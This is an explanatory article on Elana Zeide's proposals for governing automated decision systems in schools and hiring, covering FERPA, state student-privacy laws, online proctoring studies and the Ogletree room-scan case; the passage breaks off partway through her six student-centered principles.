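# Elana Zeide's proposals for governing automated decision systems in schools and workplaces

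## Elana Zeide's work and the systems and laws it concerns

Elana Zeide is a law professor at the University of Nebraska who studies automated decision systems, meaning software that scores, ranks, flags or matches people and so makes or shapes decisions about them. Most of her writing, and her fullest proposals, concern schools and the companies (vendors) that sell software to them. Her narrower work on employment deals mainly with how people get jobs, through online advertising, job-matching sites and applicant screening, and much less with how employers manage existing staff.

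According to the University of Nebraska College of Law's faculty page *Elana Zeide*, Zeide started out as a journalist, writing about pop culture in London and New York, and took a law degree at New York University in 2005. She then worked at the law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore and at Bloomberg Media before opening her own practice in privacy, media and platform law. In a podcast interview, Tech Refactored's *Automated Human Evaluation and Student Privacy* (2022), she recalled her frustration as a media lawyer with questions such as whether a journalist who befriends someone on Facebook may publish a photograph from that person's private page. Her answer to almost everything was "it depends", and she moved into academia to work on such problems herself. She held research fellowships at New York University, Princeton, Yale and UCLA, and a visiting post at Seton Hall, before Nebraska appointed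 her assistant professor of law in 2020. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Zeide's research highlights need for digital privacy laws* (2025) gives her the same title in September 2025.

Her main publications are these:

- *Student Privacy Principles for the Age of Big Data* (2016), in the *Drexel Law Review*, looks for principles to take student privacy beyond the rules on records that Congress and regulators drew up in the 1970s.
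- *The Limits of Education Purpose Limitations* (2017), in the *University of Miami Law Review*, examines laws that let companies use student data only for educational purposes.
- *The Structural Consequences of Big Data-Driven Education* (2017), in the journal *Big Data*, sets aside whether any given product works and considers how such products change who makes the decisions in a school.
- *Unpacking Student Privacy* (2017), a chapter in the *Handbook of Learning Analytics*, urges the people who build and study these tools to do more than comply with the law.
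- *Big Proctor* (2022), in the *Notre Dame Journal on Emerging Technologies*, concerns software that watches students during online exams.
- *The Silicon Ceiling* (2023), in a volume of the *UMKC Law Review* dated 2022, carries the analysis into hiring and describes an unseen barrier that arises when many institutions rely on similar data and criteria.
- *Student Privacy's Student Neglect* (2025), in the *George Washington Law Review*, argues that student privacy law puts parents and schools ahead of students, and offers six principles for reversing that.

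The 2025 article seems to have originally been titled "Student Privacy at 50: A Half-Century of Neglect". The University of Nebraska College of Law used that title in its October 2024 announcement, *Zeide's article accepted by George Washington Law Review* (2024), and some biographies of Zeide still do.

### What the software does

American school districts use an average of about 2,600 different educational technology products each, roughly three times as many as five years earlier, according to Zeide's 2025 article. Many of these products make no decisions about anyone. Those that do rely mostly on data recorded while students work. A learning platform can log when a student signs in, which parts of a video they watch and how long they pause before answering a question, details that a teacher could not write down for a whole class.

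Adaptive teaching programs use that trail to choose what a student does next. Clarke (2026) reports that two of them, DreamBox and Lexia Core5, now shape daily instruction in schools across the country. Some programs also try to diagnose why a student is struggling by dividing a subject into small concepts and tracking the student's grasp of each one. They might trace a bad grade in chemistry to some algebra the student missed the year before.

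Early warning systems combine attendance, test results, disciplinary history and demographic information to predict which students are likely to struggle, so that a counselor can step in. One such tool, which Zeide described in 2017, shows the teacher a red, yellow or green signal for each student's chance of passing. Exam monitoring software restricts what a student's computer can open during a test, monitors the student through the camera and flags behavior that departs from a model of the normal test taker. A person then reviews the flag.

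Hiring software often affects job seekers before they apply. An advertising system determines whether a job seeker sees a vacancy. Sites such as Indeed, ZipRecruiter and LinkedIn then rank the openings they recommend to job seekers and the candidates they recommend to recruiters. If the job seeker applies, a screening program may rank or reject the application. Zeide calls the companies that supply these systems "opportunity brokers", and in *The Silicon Ceiling* she extends the term to tools that identify people to recruit or promote who have not sought a new job or promotion.

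Employers have a practical reason to buy such tools, since one-click applications can bring in hundreds of candidates for a single listing, as Manshel notes in *The Bigotry of the Future*. The article describes résumé screeners, personality tests, game-based assessments and software for video interviews. Many firms begin with a crude filter. One that Zeide mentioned in the Tech Refactored interview is how long an applicant has been out of the workforce.

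### Informing a decision and making one

Zeide's article in *Big Data* distinguishes school software that informs a teacher's or administrator's decision, which is "data-informed", from software that replaces it, which is "data-driven". The red, yellow and green signals are data-informed because a teacher who sees red beside a name can still choose to phone the parents, offer extra help or conclude that the software is wrong. A program that selects and delivers the next lesson without a teacher's involvement is data-driven.

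Zeide uses "data-driven" a little loosely. She defines it as operating without human intervention, but the "big data-driven education" in the paper's title covers the whole field, including dashboards. The narrow sense is more useful because it identifies the cases where nobody at the school has made the decision.

The same dashboard could be data-informed in one district and nearly data-driven in another, because the distinction depends on how people use a product as well as on how the vendor designed it. A teacher with too many students and too little time, who acts on every red signal and ignores every green one, has in practice let the software decide. Zeide comes close to this point when she warns of a two-tier system, in which well-funded schools can let teachers depart from the software's recommendations or add their own assessment, while poorer schools may rely on the software almost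 entirely.

Zeide explains how the data-driven kind works with an example she calls greatly simplified. A student makes three attempts at a practice problem before entering the correct answer. The software adds this to the student's profile, which now shows a pattern Zeide labels "ABCD". It then compares the options for what comes next. (Zeide mentions three options but names only two, a new video and a review of the relevant part of earlier lectures.) Among past students with an ABCD profile, 70% of those who watched a new video answered the next set of questions correctly, compared with 55% of those who reviewed old material, so the software plays the video.

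The student sees only a video starting. The screen doesn't have to show the profile, the option that lost or the two percentages, and the teacher may find out only later, if at all, that there was a choice. Long before this student logged in, somebody also decided that success means getting the next set of questions right rather than, say, remembering the material a month later, and that decision is even less visible.

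The student and the teacher also cannot judge how good the prediction is. Three in ten students with this profile went wrong after watching the video, and the percentages cannot show whether this student is one of them. The example doesn't explain why each earlier student got one treatment or the other. If their teachers had sent the weakest students back to the old lectures, part of the 15-point gap would be due to differences between the students rather than the video.

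A student can ask a human tutor why they suggested a next step, and a parent can come in and complain, even though the tutor's guess may be no better founded than a data-driven tool's. In *Unpacking Student Privacy*, Zeide emphasizes that the people who judged students used to be close at hand, so families had an obvious place to take an objection. With a data-driven tool, a vendor the family has never dealt with is responsible for much of the reasoning.

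When Zeide published the example in 2017, tutoring software this sophisticated had not reached ordinary classrooms, though she thought it soon would. Adaptive programs are common there now, but not all of them choose lessons the way the example describes, and some do little more than let students move at their own pace.

### Student records, fair information practices and discrimination

The main federal law on student records in the United States is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, or FERPA. It applies to schools and education agencies that receive certain kinds of funding from the Department of Education, as Cole explains in *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA)* (2021), a report for Congress. These include most public schools, as well as colleges that take part in federal student aid. FERPA makes compliance a condition of this funding, which few institutions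 can do without, rather than banning particular practices outright.

FERPA protects "education records", meaning records that relate directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. Parents have the right to inspect these records and challenge their accuracy until the student turns eighteen or enters college, when the rights pass to the student. The school generally needs the consent of whoever holds the rights before it discloses personally identifiable information from the records to an outsider.

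There are exceptions, and the important one for software is the school official exception. A school may share records without consent if it determines that the recipient has a "legitimate educational interest" and if the information stays under the school's direct control. A company that performs a service for the school can qualify as an "official." If a district licenses an adaptive math program, for example, it can treat the vendor as a school official and share students' names, grade levels and answers without asking their parents. A parent who wants to see or dispute a record takes the matter to the school. Another exception, which Congress intended for things like yearbooks, covers "directory information" such as names, addresses and dates of birth.

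States have added nearly 400 laws of their own since 2013, by Zeide's count. Many of these laws bar vendors from selling student data or using it for targeted advertising.

FERPA, like much other privacy law, follows the Fair Information Practice Principles, or FIPPs. An organization that follows them tells people what it collects about them, obtains their consent, lets them see the data and corrects mistakes. FERPA applies these principles to schools through rights to inspect a record, challenge it and refuse disclosure. Companies apply them to consumers through privacy policies that they ask them to accept. Zeide said to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln that she just clicks "I agree" like everyone else.

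Discrimination law addresses a different concern, unequal treatment, and recognizes two ways of proving it. One is to show intent, as when an employer rejects an applicant because of her race or sex. The other is to show disparate impact, which means that a practice has an unequal and unjustified effect on a protected group. This doesn't require proof that anyone intended the effect. For example, an employer might adopt the filter for time out of the workforce without considering sex. But if more women than men have taken years off to raise children, the filter will remove more women, and the employer may then have to show that a gap in employment is relevant to the job. Much of the worry about automated systems concerns disparate impact, because a program can reproduce an old inequality without anyone intending it.

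Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, allows both kinds of claim. Title VI of the same act prohibits discrimination based on race, color or national origin in programs that receive federal money, including public schools. Federal support for disparate-impact claims has shrunk since Zeide wrote most of her work. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* cites an April 2025 executive order against this kind of liability and a December 2025 Justice Department rule that rescinded parts of the department's Title VI regulations.

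FERPA's consent rule applies to a disclosure, and a discrimination claim usually starts from a particular decision or practice. Zeide argues that much of the harm arises earlier, in how companies build whole systems, how schools and employers buy them, and how the systems connect. She does not assume that people would judge better than automated systems. In the Tech Refactored interview, she said "humans are biased, bots are biased", so she would compare the two by which process does more to prevent, detect and fix errors.

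## Why privacy rules do not govern what schools and vendors do with data

In three articles published in 2016 and 2017, Zeide argued against relying on privacy law. She wrote that FERPA controls who may see a student's records but leaves most other choices to schools, and that newer state laws do much the same. She also argued that a school buying software hands over educational judgments to the vendor, which neither kind of law addresses. Her 2025 article adds the history and describes how rarely anyone enforces these laws.

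### FERPA leaves the choices to schools

Congress passed FERPA because schools kept files on children and were careless about who saw them. The journalist Diane Divoky, whose articles Senator James Buckley cited when he introduced the bill, described how a father might learn from such a file that his son had been "unnaturally interested in girls" in fifth grade. The father could neither challenge the comment nor explain it. Controlling access to the file was a reasonable response. In *The Limits of Education Purpose Limitations*, Zeide (2017) points out that paper records also provided some privacy because a teacher could write down only a little of what happened in class, and the records stayed in a cabinet on school property.

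The first version of the law required parents' written consent for nearly every disclosure. Schools and colleges protested that they could not operate that way, and Congress loosened the rule before the end of 1974. The school official exception developed from that change. For years schools used it mainly for people such as substitute teachers and parent volunteers. In 2008 the Department of Education extended it to contractors and consultants who do work that a school would otherwise give to employees, so that schools could share data with technology vendors. A school must use "reasonable methods" to keep the data under its "direct control", but the department has given little concrete guidance on either phrase. Zeide notes that the department's guidance repeatedly resorts to "it depends", which leaves schools considerable discretion.

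In *Student Privacy Principles for the Age of Big Data*, Zeide concludes that FERPA mostly leaves institutions to manage privacy, although its stated aim is to give individuals control. *Beyond Compliance* (2017), a paper on how students understand their rights under FERPA, likewise suggests that the law gives institutions most of the power over student data. In theory a school exercises that power by considering each disclosure and deciding whether it serves a legitimate educational interest, but in practice a platform starts collecting data as soon as students log in, often without anyone at the school thinking about what it sends to the vendor.

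Some of this data may fall outside FERPA, because an adaptive program can act on a stream of clicks that no school "maintains" as a record in any ordinary sense. The *Student Privacy White Paper* (2015), from the advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, gave meal purchases and location data as examples of what FERPA's definition of an education record probably misses. It called on Congress to widen the definition and add penalties. Zeide accepted that amendments could improve transparency and security, but she thought they would not solve the main problem. She wrote that using a condition on schools' funding to control companies is "an exercise in futility" that would place impossible burdens on the schools.

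Zeide also doubted that stronger consent rules would help much. Children have to attend school, and parents who are allowed to refuse a classroom program often feel they can't, because their child would fall behind or stand out. She argues that even well-informed, voluntary consent could undermine what schools are for, a more interesting claim than the usual criticism that nobody reads the forms. A teacher can hardly run one lesson under thirty different sets of permissions, and decisions about how to teach a class are partly collective.

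A school that makes a poor choice is unlikely to face much consequence. The Education Department's main sanction is to withdraw federal funding, which would hurt the students. It has never done this in FERPA's fifty-year history. The department also needs evidence of a "policy or practice" of violations, so a single improper disclosure is not enough. In *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue to enforce FERPA. The department's inspector general found in 2018 that some complaints had gone unresolved for years and that the responsible office had no documented process for tracking them.

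### Who decides what counts as an education purpose

As classroom software spread, state legislators passed laws based largely on education purpose limitations, which allow student data to be used only for educational or school purposes. They were mainly worried about commercial use. For years the College Board, which runs the SAT, had collected sensitive information through surveys before its tests, some of it from children under thirteen, and sold it to colleges and scholarship services for marketing. In 2024 it settled with New York for $750,000.

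The most common model in 2017 was California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act, or SOPIPA, which applies directly to companies that handle data from elementary and secondary schools. It forbids them to sell the data, use it for targeted advertising or build profiles of students except for "K–12 purposes", which "customarily take place at the direction of" a school, teacher or district. Zeide counted fifteen states with this approach. Colorado instead limits vendors to the purposes in their contracts with schools, while Georgia adds any purpose that helps administer school activities.

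Zeide objects that these definitions are more procedural than substantive: they identify who may approve a use but do little to establish which uses are acceptable. This seems right about what happens inside a school, though it somewhat understates the substantive limits in the statutes as a whole. A ban on selling data is a substantive rule, and the word "customarily" should exclude some things that no ordinary school would ask a vendor to do. But if a district asks for software that scores children's persistence or predicts which of them will fail, the limitation offers no obvious ground for refusing.

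Zeide lists five defects in this way of regulating:

- **It treats educational and other purposes as separate.** A company may use the same answers to teach a student and to gauge demand for a new product.
- **It assumes that a school's purposes match its students' interests.** A school can use a prediction of failure to offer help, or to move resources toward students who are more likely to stay.
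- **It overlooks the ethics of "beta" education.** Vendors and researchers test different versions of a product on students, rarely with explicit consent or review by the ethics boards that oversee research on people. Families often cannot opt out.
- **It neglects the effects on learning.** Constant monitoring, continuous assessment and permanent records may make students less willing to experiment.
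- **It discounts how software changes education itself.** Choices about content, measurement and goals move from teachers to programs.

One of Zeide's examples is a university president who wanted to pressure the most at-risk freshmen to leave within their first month, because this would improve the retention figures used in college rankings. She doesn't name the university, but the February 2016 *Chronicle of Higher Education* story she cites has a headline about drowning bunnies, a phrase used by the president of Mount St. Mary's University in Maryland. Her two 2017 articles differ on how far the plan went. In one, the president "wanted" to push students out, and in the other he "tried to use predictive analytics" to choose them.

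FERPA's consent rule would hardly restrict such a plan. University staff would be using the university's own data for a purpose it could call educational. Improving retention is a very normal aim for a university, and an adviser could have used the same list of names to arrange tutoring. The example is therefore strong evidence against assuming that schools and students want the same thing. It also illustrates the problem with untested predictions. A forecast made in the first month will be wrong about some students, and once they have left, nobody can find out whether they would have passed.

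This example is weaker evidence for the rest of the list. The president's aim mixed education with the university's reputation, which blurs the line between purposes a little, but no vendor was trying to make money from the data. Zeide's account doesn't involve constant monitoring. A number did displace the education it was supposed to measure, but it came from the rankings, not from software, and a president could have attempted the same thing with a paper list of test scores. SOPIPA wouldn't have applied either, since it concerns schools below college level. But a high school trying to protect its graduation rate could face a similar temptation, and a rule that permits any customary school purpose might not stop it.

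Even where these laws apply, they often permit the kind of software that interests Zeide. SOPIPA allows vendors to use student data for adaptive or customized services, and many other state laws explicitly exempt personalized learning. The exemption makes sense, because a program can't adapt to a student without using data about that student. But it also allows the tutoring program in Zeide's example to build its profile, compare the options and play the video, whether or not the video was a good choice.

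### What a school hands over when it buys software

In an article in *Big Data*, Zeide asks what would remain of the problem in an "impossibly perfect world" where every product works, vendors use data only for school purposes and the analysis contains no hidden bias. She thinks three changes would still matter.

The first is that classrooms become places of permanent monitoring and record-keeping. Teachers have always watched students make mistakes, but they forgot most of them. Software can keep a record of each wrong answer and use it as feedback for the student, as part of an assessment and as evidence toward a credential, three things that schools used to keep apart. Reformers welcome this because continuous assessment could replace a single high-stakes exam, but Zeide fears that it could make every exercise high-stakes.

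She compared the obscurity students once had in the classroom to the sealing of juvenile criminal records and the removal of old bankruptcies, which rest on the idea that an early failure shouldn't follow someone forever. Some reformers wanted to put educational credentials on a blockchain, a shared ledger designed to resist alteration, which she saw as a step toward a literal permanent record. She thought giving students control over who sees the record might not protect them, because an employer could treat a refusal to share it as a sign that they had something to hide.

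It is less clear how much monitoring changes students' behavior. Zeide relies on research and legal scholarship about surveillance in general, which found that people become more cautious and conventional when they know someone is watching. Students plausibly do too. But a program that records pauses in an algebra exercise may not have the same effect as one that reads private messages, and some students may feel freer to make mistakes in front of a computer than in front of classmates.

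Teaching decisions also move to private companies. The vendor's model determines which differences between students matter, and the teacher has less room to respond to something the model leaves out, such as a death in the family. Zeide notes the irony that "personalized" instruction is in one sense highly standardized, since every student with the same profile gets the same treatment wherever they are. Parents lose influence too, because even those who get an explanation from the company may not understand it.

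The third change, that the software's measurements come to define what learning is, seems most important for Zeide's argument about law. To build a tutoring program, somebody has to divide a subject into concepts, decide what a student must do to show mastery of each one and choose what the program will maximize. Zeide accepts that teachers make similar judgments when they grade, but a software company makes them once for many schools, and they can look like technical settings. Programs also give more weight to what they can record. Writing in 2017, Zeide said they could not capture skills such as teamwork, and she worried that aims like preparing students for civic life would become an afterthought. She contrasts educational software, whose design changes the education itself, with a shopping website, whose design may influence which widget a customer buys but does not alter the widget.

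Zeide thinks privacy law misses the shift in authority from schools to vendors because it involves no improper disclosure or forbidden purpose. Her claim doesn't show that students learn less. A district could reasonably accept a vendor's definition of mastery if its students did better as a result, but Zeide argues that someone with public responsibility should make that decision knowingly.

### Textbooks, apps and procurement

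Communities argue in public, often bitterly, about which textbooks their schools should use. Zeide observes that schools often adopt software ad hoc, even though it may have more influence than textbooks over what students learn. Many classroom apps are free or charge only for upgrades, so a teacher can start using one without asking the school or district. Some districts created systems to vet apps, but even the best-funded struggled to keep up with the number of products.

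Textbook publishers are also private companies and have always chosen what to include, but a school board can read a textbook before buying it. Every student gets the same book, and it doesn't change until the next edition. An adaptive program may show each child something different, and the vendor can revise it in the middle of the year.

Zeide's argument suggests treating procurement as a decision about curriculum as well as price and data security. Her 2017 articles do not provide a checklist, but some questions follow fairly directly from them. Before signing, a district would want to know how the program defines mastery, whether a teacher can override it, how long the vendor keeps the record of a student's mistakes and whether the vendor can change the scoring without notice. Signing the contract may be the only point at which the district has any leverage. Zeide's 2025 article cites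 advice from the Consortium for School Networking, an association for school technology staff, that districts should be wary of click-through agreements whose terms a vendor can amend without telling them.

No district could hold a public debate about each of 2,600 products, so it would have to concentrate on those that teach, assess or award credit and leave others, such as the cafeteria payment system, to the usual security review. Public attention also does not guarantee a good decision, as inBloom shows. In 2013 this nonprofit, with money from the Gates Foundation, offered schools a standard database for student information. By Zeide's account, it had better security and finer controls over sharing than many of the systems schools already used. It closed within about a year, after parents' fears about surveillance and commercial use merged with wider arguments over federal power and school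 reform. Administrators had signed up before the public argument began, which is probably the worst order.

### Remedies and the idea of a data fiduciary

In her earliest proposal, from 2016, Zeide urged policymakers to move beyond individual consent and to stop using FERPA, a law about schools, to regulate vendors indirectly. That points toward rules that bind vendors themselves. In 2025 she observed that federal student privacy law still leaves schools to supervise companies that often have more expertise and bargaining power than the schools do.

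In her article on purpose limitations, Zeide looks to ethical codes for learning analytics, the analysis of data about students. One, from a 2014 meeting of academics at Asilomar, includes the principles of respect for learners, justice and openness. Under another, from the Open University in Britain, institutions should use data for students' benefit and should not define students solely by the data they can see. The plan to push out freshmen would violate either code. But a university adopts such a code voluntarily and interprets it for itself, so the president with the plan might also be responsible for applying it.

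Zeide reports that some educators want schools to act as fiduciaries for student data, and her 2025 article includes "responsible data stewardship" among its six principles. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client. An information fiduciary would owe duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality to the people the data describe. Unlike purpose limitations, a duty of loyalty would require the university president to explain how encouraging a particular student to leave served that student, not just to say that retention is an educational purpose.

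The best-known criticism of information fiduciaries comes from the law professors Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Writing about large online platforms, they argued that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and that if the company earns its money by exploiting users' data, loyalty to users would either conflict with those duties or mean very little. They also feared that the idea would distract from structural reforms, such as limits on a company's size or business model.

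The first objection is weaker for a vendor that earns its money from school subscriptions, particularly in a state that bans targeted advertising. It still has some force, because such a vendor gains from keeping data to develop new products and from making it hard for a district to switch. Public schools have no shareholders, but they have budgets and rankings to consider. They also have obligations to all their students, so a school that moves a tutor from one struggling child to another has not obviously been disloyal to the first.

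The worry about structural reform is more serious for Zeide because her own argument supports it. She says the transfer of authority would matter even if vendors behaved perfectly. A loyal vendor would still decide what mastery means for thousands of schools. Fiduciary duties could address the misuse of predictions and the careless handling of records, but to recover the educational judgment, a district would need control over procurement and some way to see and change the measures.

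There is also a good case for leaving schools some discretion, and Zeide partly accepts it, acknowledging the legitimate interests and practical needs behind it. After inBloom, some states passed strict consent laws that prevented schools from nominating students for scholarships or interfered with video recording that students with disabilities needed as an accommodation. A federal bill that passed the House of Representatives in 2023 would have narrowed the permitted purposes for sharing data and required schools to notify parents and justify disclosures to vendors. Zeide thought it would effectively eliminate the school official exception and might lead teachers to give up some materials and technology. So although she criticizes broad purposes, she doesn't call for narrow ones with consent requirements. Rules against particular harmful uses, such as using predictions to push students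 out, would fit her argument better and wouldn't restrict ordinary school administration.

Zeide has not settled on exact reforms. In 2016 she left the choice of regulator outside the scope of her article. In 2017 she wrote that general principles could guide schools but that the details would depend on local norms, students' attitudes and each institution's goals. This is understandable in a country with so many kinds of schools, but a legislator who agrees with her has little to draft from.

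The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) comes closest to regulating vendors directly at the federal level. It requires online services to obtain parental consent before collecting personal information from children under thirteen. The Federal Trade Commission lets schools consent on parents' behalf if the vendor uses the information only for educational purposes. The commission amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Vendors must now have written security and retention policies, may not keep children's data indefinitely, and need separate parental consent for third-party disclosures that are not integral to the service. The commission had also proposed writing school consent into the rule, but left it out while the Department of Education considered changes to FERPA. The retention limit partly addresses Zeide's concern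 about permanent records, and the rule binds companies directly, as she wanted, but it does not cover students thirteen and older. State laws like SOPIPA protect older students against the sale of their data and targeted advertising, but Zeide reports that states rarely enforce their student privacy laws. Neither COPPA nor the SOPIPA model gives a district a say in how an adaptive program defines success.

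## Transparency, testing and the right to contest decisions in schools

A school can publish a full account of its software and still leave a student with no way to correct a wrong result. Announcing that exam software tracks eye movements is disclosure, but technological due process requires notice, explanation and a real chance to contest a decision that software made or shaped. For example, a student would be told that the software flagged the fourteenth minute of her exam because she looked away from the screen for longer than her classmates did. She could then explain to someone with the power to withdraw the flag that she was working out a sum on paper.

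The term "technological due process" comes from the law professor Danielle Citron, who used it as the title of a 2008 article about government agencies. Some agencies' automated systems had cut off people's benefits because programmers had coded the rules incorrectly. One difficulty in applying the idea to schools is that a risk score may change how a teacher treats a student without anyone at the school thinking of it as a decision, whereas a benefits agency makes a formal decision and usually sends a letter. Zeide's 2025 article also notes that many states require schools to notify parents about how they use data, but the notices are typically written in vague legal jargon.

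### How exam software identifies a suspect

Zeide's main example is online exam monitoring, or proctoring. Many schools and colleges turned to it when the pandemic closed their exam halls, and Zeide (2022) called the result an "epic fail" in *Big Proctor*.

Zeide explained in the Tech Refactored interview that companies build their profile of the "normal" test taker from large amounts of data. Proctorio, a widely used online proctoring product, also compares each student with the others taking the exam. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, by Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, describes how it combines measures such as head movement, noise, copying and pasting, and leaving the room into a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The teacher can choose which behaviors count and how heavily.

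When students are compared with their group, someone always differs most from the average. Bergmans and colleagues cite a recommendation from the technical university in Eindhoven that staff always review the top 20% of scores, which means they would review one student in five even if nobody cheated.

People who don't fit the profile are most at risk of a false flag. Zeide's examples include students with tics, students whose disabilities affect how they move, and parents with a child banging on the door. Looking down at the desk for too long or talking to oneself can also trigger a flag. Mita, in the *Hastings Law Journal*, cites a student who said the software flagged her as cheating when she read a question aloud. *Good Proctor or "Big Brother"?* (Coghlan, Miller and Paterson, 2021) mentions reports that facial recognition in these systems has more trouble with darker skin, which may delay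 students or lock them out before the exam begins.

Companies reply that their software only raises flags and that a person decides whether anyone cheated. Human review does offer some protection, but it is weak. Coghlan and colleagues point out that instructors may trust a flag too much or not know what to make of a faint voice or a change in the light. They also contrast this with the exam hall, where an invigilator who sees two students talking can tell them to stop. A recording reviewed afterwards can only support an accusation. Even if the instructor dismisses the flag, the student may first have had to disclose a disability to explain it.

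Ian Linkletter, a librarian in British Columbia, said in a talk that Proctorio's software can remove students from an exam if it stops detecting their face or detects a second one (Linkletter (2025), in *Remote Proctoring Through an Ethical Lens*). Proctorio has been suing him since 2020 over his criticism of the product, so he is not a neutral source. But if he is right, a student who steps away to take medication could be removed from the exam before any person reviews the decision.

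### What happened when researchers cheated on purpose

In the interview, Zeide mentioned research that found these tools act "as a placebo more than anything else." She didn't name the research, but her description matches an experiment that Bergmans and colleagues ran at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and published in 2021.

Researchers testing Proctorio, software that monitors online exams, paid 30 computer science students to take a mock test on material from a course they had already passed. Six were told to cheat however they liked, five were told to act nervous but stay honest, and the other 19 took the test normally. The cheaters mostly used audio calls or virtual machines, which run a second, simulated computer inside the first.

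Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing who had cheated caught one of them and wrongly suspected one honest student. The researchers then adjusted the software's settings specifically to expose the known cheaters, but it still missed three of the six. Under the default settings, the two highest suspicion scores, 51 and 49, went to honest students, one of whom was acting nervous, while a cheater using a virtual machine scored 13.

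The reviewers found watching whole recordings so boring that all of them switched to clicking on the moments the software had highlighted. Human review is supposed to check the software, but these reviewers relied on the software to choose what they watched.

The test was so small that a system that catches a third of cheaters would miss all six about 9% of the time. The participants also had far more technical skill than most students, although an earlier informal trial had suggested that ordinary cheat sheets were practically undetectable too. Proctorio's spokesperson cited three larger studies in response, but none was a controlled experiment, according to Motherboard, Vice's technology site.

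The experiment supports only half of what Zeide says about accuracy. She called the statistics on false positives "just astounding," yet Proctorio did not flag any of the 24 honest students at Twente. That group is too small to rule out a problem with false positives. If the software wrongly flagged one honest student in twenty, there would still be a nearly 30% chance of it flagging none in a group of 24, and in an exam with a thousand honest students it would flag about fifty. The claim that these tools treat disabled and darker-skinned students unfairly is plausible, but the Twente experiment did not test it, and much of the evidence for it consists of individual reports and reasoning about how the profiles work.

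Proctoring software that detects cheating poorly can still be useful as a deterrent. Most of the Twente students believed that monitoring would deter cheating. *Online proctored assessment during COVID-19*, which examined grades in a Dutch economics program, found no convincing sign that students cheated more under online proctoring than in supervised exam rooms. Grades are an indirect measure of cheating, and the study can't separate the effect of the flags from the effect of knowing that a camera is on. If students are deterred mainly by the camera, a college could stop scoring their eye movements and still keep some of the deterrent.

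### A pause, a ban and a stopgap

Zeide accepts that there is a case for monitoring. Employers and the public need to know that graduates can do what their degrees certify, and students who studied shouldn't fall behind because they were honest or lacked hacking skills. Having people supervise students in thousands of separate bedrooms would also require a large staff. Coghlan and colleagues add that remote exams help parents, students who live far away and those with limited mobility. They think monitoring may be justified in some cases if institutions deal with the ethical problems and remain accountable.

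In her abstract, Zeide recommends a moratorium on online proctoring until companies can demonstrate that their products are accurate and fair. The standard for ending it would need to include more than a single accuracy figure. Coghlan and colleagues quote a company representative promising "95%+ accuracy." If the software is right about 95% of cheaters and 95% of honest students, and 50 students out of 1,000 cheat, it will flag about 48 cheaters and 48 honest students, so half of the flags will be wrong. A useful test would use a realistic rate of cheating and report both missed cheaters and wrongly flagged honest students, with separate results for disabled students and for students with different skin tones.

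The abstract also urges schools to reject software that depends on prolonged surveillance and "pseudoscientific automated profiling." This goes further than the moratorium, since a product could pass every accuracy test and still film a bedroom for three hours. Schools could probably still use lockdown browsers, which stop students from opening notes or other websites. Zeide said in the interview that there is some research evidence that lockdown tools protect exams, but not that detection tools do. Colleges could also change the exam format. Twente decided early in the pandemic not to rely on online proctoring, and its researchers list oral exams, take-home papers and randomized questions among the alternatives.

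Until there is wider reform, Zeide proposes that students use FERPA's "overlooked rights of review, explanation, and contestation." A college student accused of cheating could ask to see the recording and the software's flags, have the college explain them, and request a correction if they are misleading. She calls this a stopgap, which seems right because FERPA lets students challenge inaccurate records, but the Education Department does not treat it as a way to appeal the academic judgment behind a grade. A student might show that the software misread a tic and still have to persuade the professor to restore the grade.

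### The Cleveland State room scan

Ogletree, a student at Cleveland State University, successfully challenged a monitoring practice in court on constitutional grounds. While Ogletree was taking a chemistry exam at home in February 2021, a proctor asked for a camera scan of the room. Ogletree had objected beforehand because confidential papers would be visible, but complied and later sued. University policy let instructors decide whether to use room scans, according to Ballard Spahr's *Federal District Court Finds Public University Cannot Require Student to Permit Virtual*.

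The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, including public universities such as Cleveland State. In August 2022, Judge J. Philip Calabrese ruled that the university's webcam scan of a student's bedroom was a search, even though it lasted only 10 to 20 seconds. He then applied the "special needs" test, which courts use for searches with a purpose other than ordinary law enforcement, and found the scan unreasonable (Cassulo (2023), in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State Univ*). The student, Ogletree, could not take the exam on campus for health reasons, and the bedroom was the only suitable place.

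The judge also reasoned that if the university let instructors skip the scan, it could not think the scan was necessary to prevent cheating. Zeide found this "sort of a weird backhanded thing." The university had presumably expected credit for making scans optional, and a stricter college could perversely conclude that it should scan everyone. But the judge had good reason to doubt that the scans were necessary. The Twente reviewers found them of little use because students moved the camera too fast or didn't show their desks.

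In December 2022 the court barred Cleveland State from scanning Ogletree's room without either express consent or a reasonable alternative. The judge declined to give other students the same protection, finding that this "would be overly broad" (Bloomberg Law, *Cleveland State Student Wins Court Ban on Dorm Room Exam Scans*, 2022). The university appealed the following month. Linkletter said in 2025 that companies had responded to the ruling by renaming room scans "desk scans."

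The victory is narrow for Zeide's purposes. It doesn't apply to private colleges, and it concerned only a few seconds of video before the exam, not the hours of monitoring that followed. A college could drop the scan but keep the suspicion scores, without giving students a better way to contest them.

### Putting students before parents and schools

In her 2025 article, Zeide extends the argument from exams to student privacy law as a whole. The article is mainly about children in elementary and secondary school, while the proctoring debate has mostly been about colleges. She attributes the law's neglect of students to two models.

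In the parent-centered model, parents control information about their children. Alongside FERPA, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment requires parents' consent before schools can make children answer surveys on subjects such as religion, sexual behavior or mental health. This control can protect children, as it did in 1973, when a mother won a court order against a personality test that her child's school planned to use to identify future drug users for compulsory therapy. But parental control doesn't help a student who needs privacy from a parent. Zeide describes Jordan, a teenager whose family doesn't know that Jordan is nonbinary. Jordan's state is considering a law that would make teachers tell parents when students question their gender identity.

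The school-centered model relies on schools to use information well, mainly through FERPA's exceptions to consent. Zeide's most alarming example is Pasco County, Florida, where the school district shared grades and disciplinary records with local police. The police used the records in a program to predict which children might become criminals, then visited and harassed those children at home.

She proposes six principles for a student-centered alternative:

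- recognizing students' growing autonomy
- safeguarding intellectual privacy, for example with areas free of surveillance in school libraries
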